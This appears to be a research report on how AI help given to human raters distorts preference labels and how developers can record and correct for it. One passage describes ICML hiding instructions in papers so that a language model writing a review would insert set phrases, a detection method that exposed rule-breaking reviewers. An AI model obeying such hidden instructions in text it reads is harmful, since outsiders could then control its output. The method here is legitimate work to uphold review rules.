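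These experiments suggest that AI assistance could influence preference labels, but they don't measure how large the effect would be. It could be smaller than in the autocomplete studies, where the researchers biased the tools on purpose, since an ordinary chatbot may be more balanced. But people probably hold firmer views about the death penalty than about two toasts they have just read, so their preferences between toasts may be easier to sway.

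### Telling raters where a suggestion comes from

In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling raters that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Overlap with GPT-4 stayed between 81% and 87% for all three ways of showing suggestions, so naming the source changed it by at most about six points. Raters also found the suggestions about equally helpful and took about as long, 78.8 seconds with the source named and 78.0 without. Some raters who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that an AI wrote them, which would have made the two groups more alike.

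Developers should still tell raters when suggestions come from AI, because raters can't report their use of AI accurately if they don't know they used it. But raters can't learn from the label "AI" how often the suggestions are wrong or in what way, and the label does not seem to make them more independent.

More explicit warnings have had mixed results. In the *Science Advances* study, researchers told people before or after the task that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", Mor Naaman of Cornell University told Scientific American. Participants tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views.

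Warnings worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, where people classified images of tissue samples with help from an AI that made consistent mistakes. Participants who had read a warning picked up less of the AI's bias. The samples had right answers, so a suspicious participant could look again and check. Someone who has just read an AI's praise of a wedding toast has no similar way to tell how much the praise raised their opinion of the toast.

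Warnings can also make people ignore good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive when correcting misconceptions about economics if people believed it was politically biased. It argued for views that academic economists share, so some of those people probably rejected correct information.

A better protection is to collect the rater's answer before showing any suggestion, as *WhoSaidIt* did to avoid swaying its annotators. This preserves an unassisted label, but people can still change their minds afterwards. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it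 agreed.

### Raters who miss a swapped choice

All of this assumes that raters have their own preferences, which AI help could change. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well people know what they have just chosen. It used choice blindness, a method psychologists developed by asking people to pick the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handing them the photo they had not picked.

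Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and gave each 20 pairs of AI answers from a public preference dataset. After some choices, Wu showed people the answer they had chosen on a new page and asked them to justify it. On four of the 20 pairs, Wu instead showed them the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did.

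One participant preferred a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

The written justifications suggest that many people remembered more than this. In 34.5% of cases, the reasons fitted the person's original choice, even though the other answer was on the screen. In 21%, they fitted the answer shown. Another 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". AI models did most of the classifying, and Wu checked the results. Nine people who had never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, so some may have noticed it and kept quiet.

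The experiment is not evidence that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because in an ordinary project the click records the rater's choice and nobody swaps it. The experiment's page also showed only one answer at a time, so people could not compare the two again.

But it does suggest that a rater's approval is a poor safeguard when software fills in the choice. If a tool preselects answer B and asks the rater to confirm it, some raters will, and some may write a sensible reason for it. This fits Schroeder and colleagues' finding that highlighting GPT-4's labels in advance produced the most unanimous agreement with those labels.

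### Swapped labels in a reward model

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a share of the 160,800 training pairs. The table shows how a small reward model with 86 million parameters performed on pairs it had not seen in training.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's choice changed |
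|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy doesn't reflect much of the damage, because it depends only on which answer scores higher. The preferred answer's average lead in score shrank much faster than accuracy did. It fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or when about 33% were wrong for a larger model with two billion parameters.

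Under the Bradley-Terry formula, randomly swapped labels shrink the preferred answer's lead. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer B, which puts its score 2.20 above the other answer's. If 10% of the labels are swapped at random, 82% of the recorded choices favour B, and its lead falls to 1.52. With 30% swapped, the share is 66% and the lead 0.66. B stays ahead in both cases, but training pushes a model much less strongly towards answers like it.

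Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a reward model trained on unswapped labels to evaluate the chosen answers. The chosen answers got worse as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than answers picked at random. The reward models trained on swapped labels still gave rising scores as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress.

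The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed 40% of the small model's choices, whereas swapping those on the 30% with the widest gaps changed 23%. AI advice seems likely to influence raters most on close calls, where they have the least reason to resist it.

These results don't measure the harm from AI help, because advice is not random. Random swaps weaken B's lead but can't put A ahead unless they affect more than half of the labels. An adviser that favours A can put it ahead by changing far fewer labels, since every change helps A. Good advice would correct labels. The models were also small, and the larger of the two tolerated more errors, so the reward models that companies use may be less fragile.

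### How fixed a rater's own preference is

Raters are often inconsistent even without AI help. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two differently worded requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

Most people were more consistent than this. When the same person rated the harm of two prompts with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time. Together with the justifications in Wu's experiment that matched the original choice, this suggests that raters have real but imprecise preferences, at least when the answers involve something they care about.

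A rater's own preference is therefore better described as a tendency than a fixed fact. Someone might choose the funny toast 75% of the time, depending on their mood and what they have just read. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. If a chatbot's praise raises that to 90%, it has changed the preference, even though the person would usually have chosen the same toast anyway.

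This makes the influence of AI hard to detect in any one person. Someone who chooses the funny toast 75% of the time will, if asked twice, give different answers 37.5% of the time even without AI. A rater who changes their mind after seeing a suggestion may have changed it anyway, so researchers need to compare many choices made with and without help.

AI advice can distort preference labels even when preferences are this loose. Mood and recent reading differ between raters, so their effects partly cancel out when a developer collects many labels. But advice from a single chatbot pushes all raters the same way, so collecting more labels does not remove its effect.

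### The nearest test with preference labels

Liu and colleagues came closest to testing AI help on preference labels themselves. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of answer pairs, with a different amount of help for each, and used the labels to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of standard tests:

| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
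| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines, chatbots and specialised models | 74.2 |

This result favors permitting AI help. The gain of 3.2 points is much larger than the differences between the three sets of pairs, which accounted for at most 0.6 points in an earlier check. The 0.4-point gain from unassisted labels is within that range, so it is hard to distinguish from no gain. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from chatbots, because the full procedure also required annotators to search the web when checking facts and to have code run when checking programs.

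Liu and colleagues also did not measure whether the assisted labels matched what the annotators would have preferred on their own. Shi and colleagues included pairs of chatbot replies in their experiments, but they asked people to work out which reply a user had preferred, so they too measured correct answers and not the raters' taste. Several of Liu and colleagues' tests also reward correctness, including in mathematics and code. A developer wants higher scores on such tests for tasks like tax returns, but the scores could rise while the labels became a worse record of which wedding toasts people liked.

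## Recording which help was used

In an experiment like Liu and colleagues', an analyst cannot separate the effect of chatbots from that of web searches without knowing which help each rater used on each pair. A developer who permits help therefore needs to record the help used for every label.

One record per work session is too coarse, because people often use AI for only part of a task. A rater who declares "I used ChatGPT today" may have used it on two pairs out of fifty. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the studies those workers had completed. In 40% of the submissions with AI help, the worker had exchanged just one message and reply with ChatGPT during the study. In the others, the time from first message to last covered a median of 29% of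 the study.

### What a useful record contains

For studies that permit limited AI use, Velutharambath and colleagues advise including concrete examples of allowed and forbidden uses in the instructions and requiring workers to disclose how they used AI. Researchers should consider recording which tool workers used, what kind of help it gave and how much they relied on it. Researchers could also log workers' interactions with the tool to help interpret the data, but not to exclude people.

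This advice was written for free-text answers. A preference project should also record whether the AI recommended one of the answers, and what the rater chose before and after the help. Reliance is the hardest item to ask about, because people in the autocomplete experiments tended not to notice that their views had shifted. It is safer to ask raters factual questions, such as whether the AI recommended an answer, and to infer reliance from their choices.

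Here is an invented record for the ibuprofen question, from a project that supplies its own tool:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pair and rater | Pair 2041, rater 7F3K (a random code) |
| Rule in force | Supplied tool allowed, outside chatbots forbidden |
| Tool and version | Evidence finder 2.3, with the name and date of its underlying model |
| Kind of help | Selected evidence |
| Text shown | "Regular use can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys", with a link to a drug reference |
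| Verdict suggested | No |
| Choice before help | A slightly better |
| Choice after help | B better |
| Time spent | 95 seconds before help, 40 seconds after |
| Other help declared | None |
| Source of the record | Log for the supplied tool, rater's statement for other help |

In this record, the rater's first choice is evidence of their own preference. The second is evidence of an informed preference, because the rater changed their mind after reading a relevant fact and no verdict. The version number matters because a developer may update the model behind a tool, which could change the tool's advice on the same pair. The time is a rough check on attention, since a rater who moved on after two seconds probably didn't read the quotation.

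Raters also need a clear definition of each kind of help. Sehgal and colleagues distinguish between AI that supplies part of what the study is meant to collect from the person and AI that only edits, translates or explains. In a preference project, a chatbot's opinion about the better answer belongs in the first group and a translation in the second. The researchers used a language model to sort the ChatGPT exchanges, and the lead author checked a sample by hand. The model's labels and the lead author's agreed well on whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response (a kappa of 0.84) and slightly less well on whether it had given any usable help (0.71). A developer with full logs could probably classify the help this way without asking raters.

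The record needs separate entries for "none" and "unknown". An empty field should never count as "no help", because it may mean only that nobody asked.

These fields belong beside each label in the dataset. A general statement that raters could use chatbots, like the one Liu and colleagues provide, doesn't show later users which labels rest on a chatbot's advice. The dataset's documentation can explain the fields. Datasheets for datasets, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, already includes questions about the collection process, who did the work and what they were paid, so a description of the permitted help would fit there.

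### Four ways to collect the record

Depending on what it wants to find out, a developer can ask raters afterwards which help they used, log their use of a supplied tool, collect two judgments from each rater, or decide at random which items get help.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration after the task | Which labels had help from any tool, according to the raters | Help that raters forget or hide |
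| Supplied tool with a log | Exactly what the tool showed | Use of other tools, and what the rater would have chosen alone |
| One judgment alone, then one with help | Whether the rater's choice changed | Whether a second look without help would have changed it too |
| Random assignment of items to help or no help | The average effect of offering help | Whether help changed a particular label |

A declaration is easy to collect and can cover a chatbot on the rater's phone, but developers should ask for one on every item. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a set of experiments on AI use in surveys, asked respondents whether they had used a language model as part of the survey. That is enough to estimate how many people used one, but not to identify which answers they used it for.

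A log preserves the exact text, which few raters could reproduce from memory, but it covers only one tool. Among the workers who gave Sehgal and colleagues their ChatGPT histories, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers could not see that activity.

Random assignment lets the developer estimate the average effect of offering help without knowing what any single rater would have done alone. Suppose 55% of raters choose answer B on pairs without help and 68% choose it on similar pairs with help. Offering help raised B's share by about 13 percentage points, but nobody can tell which of the assisted raters would have chosen B anyway. If a fifth of the unassisted raters secretly use a similar chatbot, the estimate will understate the effect of help.

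The designs work best together. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, planned an experiment for its 2026 reviewing that combines a supplied tool with random assignment. For each paper, a participating reviewer works without help, with a language model and minimal guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance. The conference logs everything reviewers type and everything the model writes, and replaces names with random codes. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing which ones had help.

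NeurIPS assigns the conditions paper by paper, so the same reviewer can work both with and without the model, and differences between reviewers matter less. But a reviewer may apply something learned from the model on one paper to the next. Similarly, a rater who reads about ibuprofen and kidney damage while using the model on one pair will still know about it when judging a similar question without the model. Keeping related questions in the same condition for each rater would reduce this problem.

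### Asking the same rater twice

A rater who judges a pair alone and then again with help may anchor on the first choice and look for reasons to keep it, perhaps having written a justification for it. The change between the two choices then understates how much the same help would influence a rater who saw it from the start. Anchoring makes the final label more accurate when the rater resists wrong advice, but less accurate when the advice is right.

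A developer can measure anchoring by showing the help to a separate group of raters from the start. Suppose 40% of raters choose B without help and 55% choose it on a second look with help, while 65% of the separate group choose B. The help then raised B's share by 15 points among raters who had already made a choice and by 25 points among those who had not.

Some of the 15 points may not be due to the help, because people also change their minds when they reread the answers. To measure this, a third group should judge the pairs twice without help. If B's share rises by 5 points in that group, only about 10 of the 15 points come from the help.

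Raters may also put less effort into their first judgment if they know that help is coming. It's better to offer the second round on a random selection of pairs, so that raters can't count on it, than to just hide the help until they submit a choice. Hiding it won't work for long, because raters will learn the routine after a few pairs.

This also saves money. Schroeder and colleagues paid their raters $12 an hour. At that rate, a four-minute judgment costs 80 cents, and another 90 seconds with help costs 30 cents. Judging 10,000 pairs once would cost $8,000. Judging them all again with help would add $3,000, which could instead buy 3,750 more unassisted judgments. If the developer only wants to know how often help changes people's minds, a second round on 2,000 random pairs would cost $600. A second round on every pair makes sense only if the developer needs both kinds of label for each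 one. Specialists charge much more, but the proportions would be similar.

### Two reviewing policies at one conference

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compared a ban on AI assistance with limited permission to use it. Its reviewers are researchers who score other researchers' papers. They have more expertise than most raters, and many have papers of their own at stake. But like raters, they compare written work with a set of criteria and could easily ask a chatbot to do it.

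The ICML rules set out two policies. The conservative one forbade language models at every stage, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, provided the model met privacy conditions. Reviewers could not ask it to summarize the paper, identify strengths and weaknesses, or suggest questions for the authors. The rules suggested that reviewers write down their judgment outside the chatbot and return to the chatbot only to polish the text.

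Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that opinion was too divided for a single rule. In a small survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban and about 30% the permissive policy. The organisers also recognised that allowing AI to polish reviews would make some detection tools useless, because they can't show whether a reviewer asked AI for better wording or for an opinion.

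*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests comparing the permissive and conservative policies. In the first, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random 10% of them to the conservative one. They accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of the others. The two groups' average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. In the second, they randomly assigned willing reviewers to one of the policies and compared their scores on 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups. The average difference was 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

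The permissive policy made reviews 5.5–7% longer but had almost no effect on verdicts. This is encouraging for developers who want to let raters use AI for translation or background facts. It is weaker evidence about AI opinions, which both policies prohibited. Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment compared the policies rather than actual AI use. The results are also averages, so AI help could have raised some papers' scores and lowered others' without changing the average.

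To catch violations of the ban, the organisers hid instructions in each paper that told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of those reviewers. The exposed reviews were only about 1.5% of those written under the ban, but the method mainly caught people who gave the whole paper to a model and copied its answer.

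An anonymous survey after reviewing ended found far more use. Of the reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded people the organisers had already caught. Among those under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used one, and 36.5% had used it in at least one forbidden way. For example, 14.8% had asked it to identify strengths or weaknesses. The rules did not clearly allow or forbid using it to check technical correctness, which 40.7% had done.

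Even these figures may be too low. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified only 52.2% of a weighted sample of reviews of conservative-policy papers as fully human. It may have wrongly flagged some reviews, but the 1,486 survey respondents were also a small and unusually conscientious group. Of the reviewers in the survey, 41% had won the conference's top award, compared with 25% of all reviewers.

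For a preference project, the main lesson is that permitting mild help does not make people honest about stronger help. ICML allowed its reviewers to use AI for many things, but more than a third still went beyond what was allowed. Some told Kim and colleagues that they were overworked, and others that they didn't know which uses were allowed. Kim and colleagues suggest an "LLM usage form" on which reviewers could describe how they used a model, for example to check a theorem. Such a form could make the rules clearer, provided reviewers don't get into trouble for filling it in honestly.

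### When honesty costs money

Under a strict ban, a rater who declares help may lose pay or work, while one who uses it without saying so will probably be paid. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues observed, almost exactly the same share as for unassisted ones. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where the study's instructions explicitly forbade AI and a payment decision had been made.

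Researchers who notice AI use often punish it. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had seen it in their data, 38.6% rejected submissions and the same share blocked workers. If workers expect this, fewer will disclose that they used AI.

People also hide AI use when they are unsure of the rules. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) surveyed freelancers and their clients. About 66% of the freelancers thought they were allowed to use AI, while 78% of the clients said they would permit it, a gap that could be due to chance. But significantly more freelancers than clients considered disclosure unnecessary. Freelancers also risked a client demanding a refund after learning about AI use. A developer should therefore tell raters both that help is allowed and that they must declare it.

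Participants may be more willing to admit using AI if they are promised that it won't count against them, but there is little evidence for this. In a survey described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, researchers promised about 800 Prolific participants that admitting AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies. About a third said they had used it to answer open-ended survey questions. When Sehgal and colleagues directly asked 504 Prolific workers in July 2026 whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, 11.3% said yes. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the promise may not explain the difference.

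The ICML survey has a similar limitation. Its respondents were anonymous, and the conference had already made its decisions, so they had little to lose by telling the truth. But the organisers did not ask a comparable group of named respondents the same question. None of these studies isolates how a penalty affects honesty.

A developer could test this with a supplied tool. After each batch, raters would declare which items they had used it on, and the developer would compare their answers with the tool's log. The developer would tell a random half of the raters that declaring help never affects their pay or future work, and give the other half the project's usual terms. Raters should know that the tool keeps a log, which would probably make them more honest about using it than about using a chatbot on their phone. The test would therefore give an upper limit on honesty about outside help.

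Whatever the test shows, the payment rules should not reward raters for hiding help. If the developer needs an unassisted label and a rater declares help, the developer can pay for the assisted label and give the pair to another rater. A bonus for unassisted work would be risky because raters could earn it by not declaring the help they used.

### Counting users without identifying them

Survey researchers use list experiments to ask about behaviour that people may not want to admit. People in one group read several harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. People in another group do the same with the sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group's average is 1.20 and the second's is 1.34, about 14% of people have done the sensitive thing. The method assumes that the additional statement doesn't change people's answers to the others and that they report the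 total truthfully (*Hidden Topics*, 2026).

Sehgal and colleagues used this method with 1,996 Prolific workers. One of the harmless statements was that the worker's latest study had involved audio or video. The sensitive one was "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." They estimated that 14.2% of workers had done this, compared with 11.3% who admitted it when asked directly. The difference was not statistically significant, so secrecy had no clear effect on people's answers.

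Both figures still look low. About 63% of workers in a follow-up to the survey used ChatGPT at least weekly, and among the weekly users who donated their histories, 68% had used it on at least one study. If the donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43% of the surveyed workers should have said yes. The donors may not have been typical, and they had many chances to use ChatGPT, having completed an average of about 1,750 studies each during the period covered. But a worker who asked ChatGPT one question two years ago could easily have forgotten it. A list experiment can make embarrassed workers more comfortable reporting their use, but it doesn't help them remember it, which is another reason to ask for declarations right after each item.

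The method is also imprecise. With 1,996 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.7% to 18.7%. The direct question gave a narrower interval with a quarter as many people. A developer with 200 raters could expect a margin of about 14 points either way, which would make an estimate of 14% almost useless.

Even with a perfect estimate, the developer could not identify which labels were assisted, because the method protects raters by hiding which statements were true of them. The share of raters who have ever used AI is also not the same as the share of labels that were assisted. Most of Sehgal and colleagues' donors had used ChatGPT on a study, but only 1% of their submissions had such help, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

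An anonymous estimate can still be used to check declarations if both cover the same period. Suppose 5% of raters declare help during a month, and a sufficiently large list experiment suggests that 20% used it. The developer can then infer that most raters who used help didn't declare it, and that some labels marked "none" were made with help.

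## Comparing and correcting assisted labels

An analyst with good records can tell which labels were made with AI help, but the assisted and unassisted labels may still not be comparable. When raters choose when to ask a chatbot, the two sets of labels cover different pairs and come from different people.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs, 800 easy and 200 hard, and each pair has a right answer. They are allowed to use a chatbot if they declare it, and they do so on 10% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones.

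| Pairs | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% of 720 | 95% of 80 |
| Hard | 60% of 60 | 70% of 140 |
| All | 87.7% of 780 | 79.1% of 220 |

The chatbot makes raters more accurate on both easy and hard pairs, yet assisted labels are almost nine points less accurate overall than unassisted ones because most of them are on hard pairs. Differences in which pairs get assistance can also mislead when there is no right answer. If raters mostly ask for help when the two options seem about equally good, assisted labels will show smaller preference margins than unassisted ones, even if the help doesn't change any rater's judgment.

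Raters who use AI also differ from those who don't. Beck and colleagues found that people who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected, and they probably also use it more. A small group of raters can also dominate the assisted labels, as happened among Sehgal and colleagues' workers. Raters who disclose using AI may be more careful in general than those who hide it, in which case comparing the two groups' labels would partly measure carefulness.

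Comparing assisted and unassisted labels on the same pair removes differences in difficulty but not differences between raters. Randomly assigning who gets help on which pair balances both, along with any differences that nobody recorded, so on average the two groups differ only in the help.

The analyst must then compare all raters who were offered help, whether or not they used it, with raters who were not offered it. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the original problem. Suppose offering help raises answer B's share by 13 percentage points, and 65% of the raters who get the offer open the tool. If the offer has no effect on raters who don't open it, the average effect on those who do is 13 / 0.65, or 20 percentage points.

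### Adding the suggestion to the formula

A developer who wants to train on assisted labels needs to separate the pull of the suggestion from the appeal of the answers. One way is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula. It is easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. In the ordinary formula, the log-odds equal the difference in scores, r_A − r_B. With a suggestion term they become

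log-odds of choosing A = r_A − r_B + s × g.

Here s is 1 if the AI recommended A, −1 if it recommended B, and 0 if the rater saw no recommendation. The number g is the strength of the suggestion.

In the earlier example, 40% of raters choose answer A without advice and 58% choose it when a model recommends it. The log-odds of choosing A are −0.41 without advice and 0.32 with it, so g is about 0.73. The reward model can now learn a score difference of −0.41 from both kinds of label, and answer B still scores higher. The developer can also use g on pairs that have only assisted labels, if the recommendation influences raters equally there. If 70% of assisted raters chose a recommended answer, the log-odds are 0.85. Subtracting 0.73 leaves 0.12, so about 53% would have chosen it unaided.

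Assisted labels alone cannot determine g if every rater of a pair saw the same recommendation. A score difference of −0.41 with a suggestion effect of 0.73 predicts the same 58% as a score difference of 0.32 with no suggestion effect. Collecting more pairs may not help. If the adviser always recommends the longer answer, a reward model can fit the assisted labels equally well by scoring longer answers higher.

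The developer therefore needs unassisted labels from similar raters on a random selection of the same pairs. The selection should include pairs where the AI recommended the popular answer and pairs where it recommended the unpopular one, since raters may follow one kind of recommendation more often than the other. It also has to be fairly large, because with 500 assisted and 500 unassisted choices on pairs like the one above, the 95% margin of error on g is about ±0.25.

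The strength of a suggestion can also vary with working conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fitted a similar model to a pathology experiment in which people made an estimate alone and then saw an AI's. Their final estimate rose by 0.55 for each point in their initial estimate and by 0.44 for each point in the AI's. The AI's influence appeared to be stronger under time pressure, so a g measured on unhurried raters would undercorrect the labels of hurried ones. The AI's estimate influenced people whether it would have improved or worsened their own, and a suggestion term likewise measures how much the AI changed a label without showing whether the change did harm.

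### CleverLabel

The suggestion term assumes that advice shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every pair. Another possibility, which the report's earlier example used, is that a fixed share of the people who would have rejected an answer accept it once an AI recommends it. The two rules agree at 40% but not elsewhere:

| Would choose the answer unaided | Choose it if g = 0.73 | Choose it if 30% of the others switch |
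|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% | 58% | 58% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |

The difference is largest for unpopular answers, so a developer could find out which rule fits better by collecting unassisted labels on pairs where the AI recommended an unpopular answer.

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, found that a rule of the switching kind fitted people who classified ambiguous images with a suggested class on the screen. The share who accepted a suggestion rose almost in a straight line with the share who would have chosen that class unaided. Their correction, CleverLabel, runs this line backwards:

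B = (A − d) / (u − d).

In this formula, A and B are shares of people, not the two answers. A is the share who accepted the suggestion, and B is the estimated share who would have chosen the same thing unaided. The offset d is the acceptance rate for a suggestion that nobody would have chosen unaided, and the upper bound u is the rate for one that everybody would have chosen unaided. Schmarje and colleagues set u at 0.99 because they expected a few people to reject any suggestion, either by mistake or because they disagreed with it. If B comes out below 0 or above 1, they set it to 0 or 1 respectively.

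If 58% of raters accept a recommended answer and d is 0.30, B is 0.28 / 0.69, or about 41%. If d is 0.10, the same labels give 0.48 / 0.89, or about 54%. Changing d therefore changes the estimate of which answer most people would have preferred.

The value of d is hard to measure and varies by dataset, from 0 to 65% in Schmarje and colleagues' estimates. They first tried to measure it by showing suggestions that no unaided person had chosen, but the annotator, one of the authors, knew about the effect and accepted almost none of them. They then used 20 images per dataset whose suggested class had some support, and multiplied the result by 1.3 because it was consistently too low.

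For most of their tests, they used a cautious offset of 0.10 throughout instead of a precise value. This reduced the bias in all four sets of real annotations, but by only 20% to 65%. On images of mouse bones, for example, the average share for the suggested class was 73.2% without suggestions and 85.0% with them, and the correction lowered it only to 82.3%. The measured offset for those images was around 0.4, so a setting of 0.10 was bound to leave most of the bias.

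CleverLabel also needs many judgments per item. Its bias correction helped most at about 20 or more annotations per image. With three raters and an offset of 0.30, the estimated unaided share is 53% if two accept the suggestion and 5% if one does, so a single vote changes the estimate by 48 percentage points. A preference project with small panels would have to pool many similar pairs. Much of the paper's reported improvement came from a separate step that blends in typical confusions between classes, such as one species with another. That step has no obvious equivalent for preference labels, because "answer A" is a different text in every pair.

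Schmarje and colleagues advise against suggestions where bias is unacceptable, unless the suggestions make people about three times as fast. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions did not make their raters any faster. By Schmarje and colleagues' rule, a developer who sees the same result and wants people's own preferences should collect unassisted labels rather than rely on a correction.

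### The correction in object detection

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) used CleverLabel on real labels in a larger project, reported in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. They had crowd workers relabel four well-known collections of photographs and street scenes. At least 11 people classified each object, with a proposed class shown on the page. To measure the effect of the proposals, the researchers also had 11 people classify 1,000 objects from each collection without them, and did this separately for 11 categories of COCO, one of the collections. Classifying objects without proposals took about twice as long.

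The bias depended heavily on the subject. Proposals raised the average share for the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 7.0 in the Pascal VOC collection, but not at all in the KITTI street scenes. The researchers used half of the unassisted labels to choose among 371 versions of the correction. The best versions cut the bias to 7.2 points for kitchen objects and 3.2 for Pascal VOC. These figures may slightly understate the remaining bias, since they cover all the unassisted labels, including the half used for tuning.

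Both of those reductions came from a simpler method that Penquitt and colleagues call CleverLabel Lite. It multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. For a choice between two answers, this is equivalent to the suggestion term, because multiplying the odds by a factor shifts the log-odds by a constant. With a factor of 0.5, a share of 58% is halved to 29% while the other answer stays at 42%, and rescaling turns the 29% into 41%. The search selected this version for five of the 14 groups of images, including the three with the largest bias, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour the switching rule over a constant shift.

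Classifying images is very different from judging preferences, and nobody seems to have tested either correction on preference labels. The KITTI result is still a useful warning that a developer who borrows an offset from another project could "correct" a bias that its own raters do not have.

### A large cheap sample and a small trusted one

Developers often want to know only how frequently people prefer one model to another, which they can estimate without correcting each label or having a theory of how suggestions work. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large set of predictions with a small set of trusted observations. The method was designed for machine learning predictions, but assisted labels can be used instead.

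Suppose 62% of 10,000 assisted labels favour model A over model B. The developer also collects both assisted and unassisted labels on another 500 randomly chosen pairs. On these pairs, 63% of the assisted labels favour A, compared with 55% of the unassisted ones, so assistance raised A's share by 8 percentage points. Subtracting those 8 points from the original 62% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

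The general formula has a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the cheap labels:

estimate = λ × 62% + (55% − λ × 63%).

This gives 54% with λ = 1 and 55% with λ = 0, which uses only the unassisted sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the assisted labels are, and that with a well-chosen λ it is never less precise than the estimate from the unassisted sample alone.

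The gain in precision depends on how often the two kinds of label agree on the same pair. With the best λ, if they agree on 90% of the 500 pairs, the result is as precise as one from about 1,300 unassisted labels. If they agree on 75%, it is as precise as one from about 650. When different people supply the two labels, 75% agreement is more realistic, since that is roughly how often two raters agree. Asking the same person twice would raise agreement, but anchoring on the first choice would make the measured effect of assistance too small.

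Correction may face a firmer limit when the labels being corrected come from an AI alone. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

The 500 pairs must also be representative. If the developer double-labels only the pairs that raters found easy, the 8-point correction will be too small for the rest. The developer can choose more hard pairs if it knows each pair's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a related method, design-based supervised learning, for human labels sampled in this way. The paper itself finds that corrections can be more efficient when researchers keep an AI's full probabilities rather than only its top choice. Raters' grades, such as "slightly better",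 might be worth keeping for the same reason.

Live comparison sites may use early votes to decide which models to compare next. Most methods assume that earlier answers do not affect which models are compared next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which develops a ranking method for cases where they do. Developers may also stop collecting data as soon as the results look precise enough, which invalidates ordinary margins of error. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers estimates that remain valid no matter when the developer stops.

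### Counting raters who share an adviser

Removing an average bias does not make raters independent again. Kohli applied a formula to AI judges that gives the effective number of raters as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, five raters count as about 1.7 independent ones. Hiring more raters achieves little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is two.

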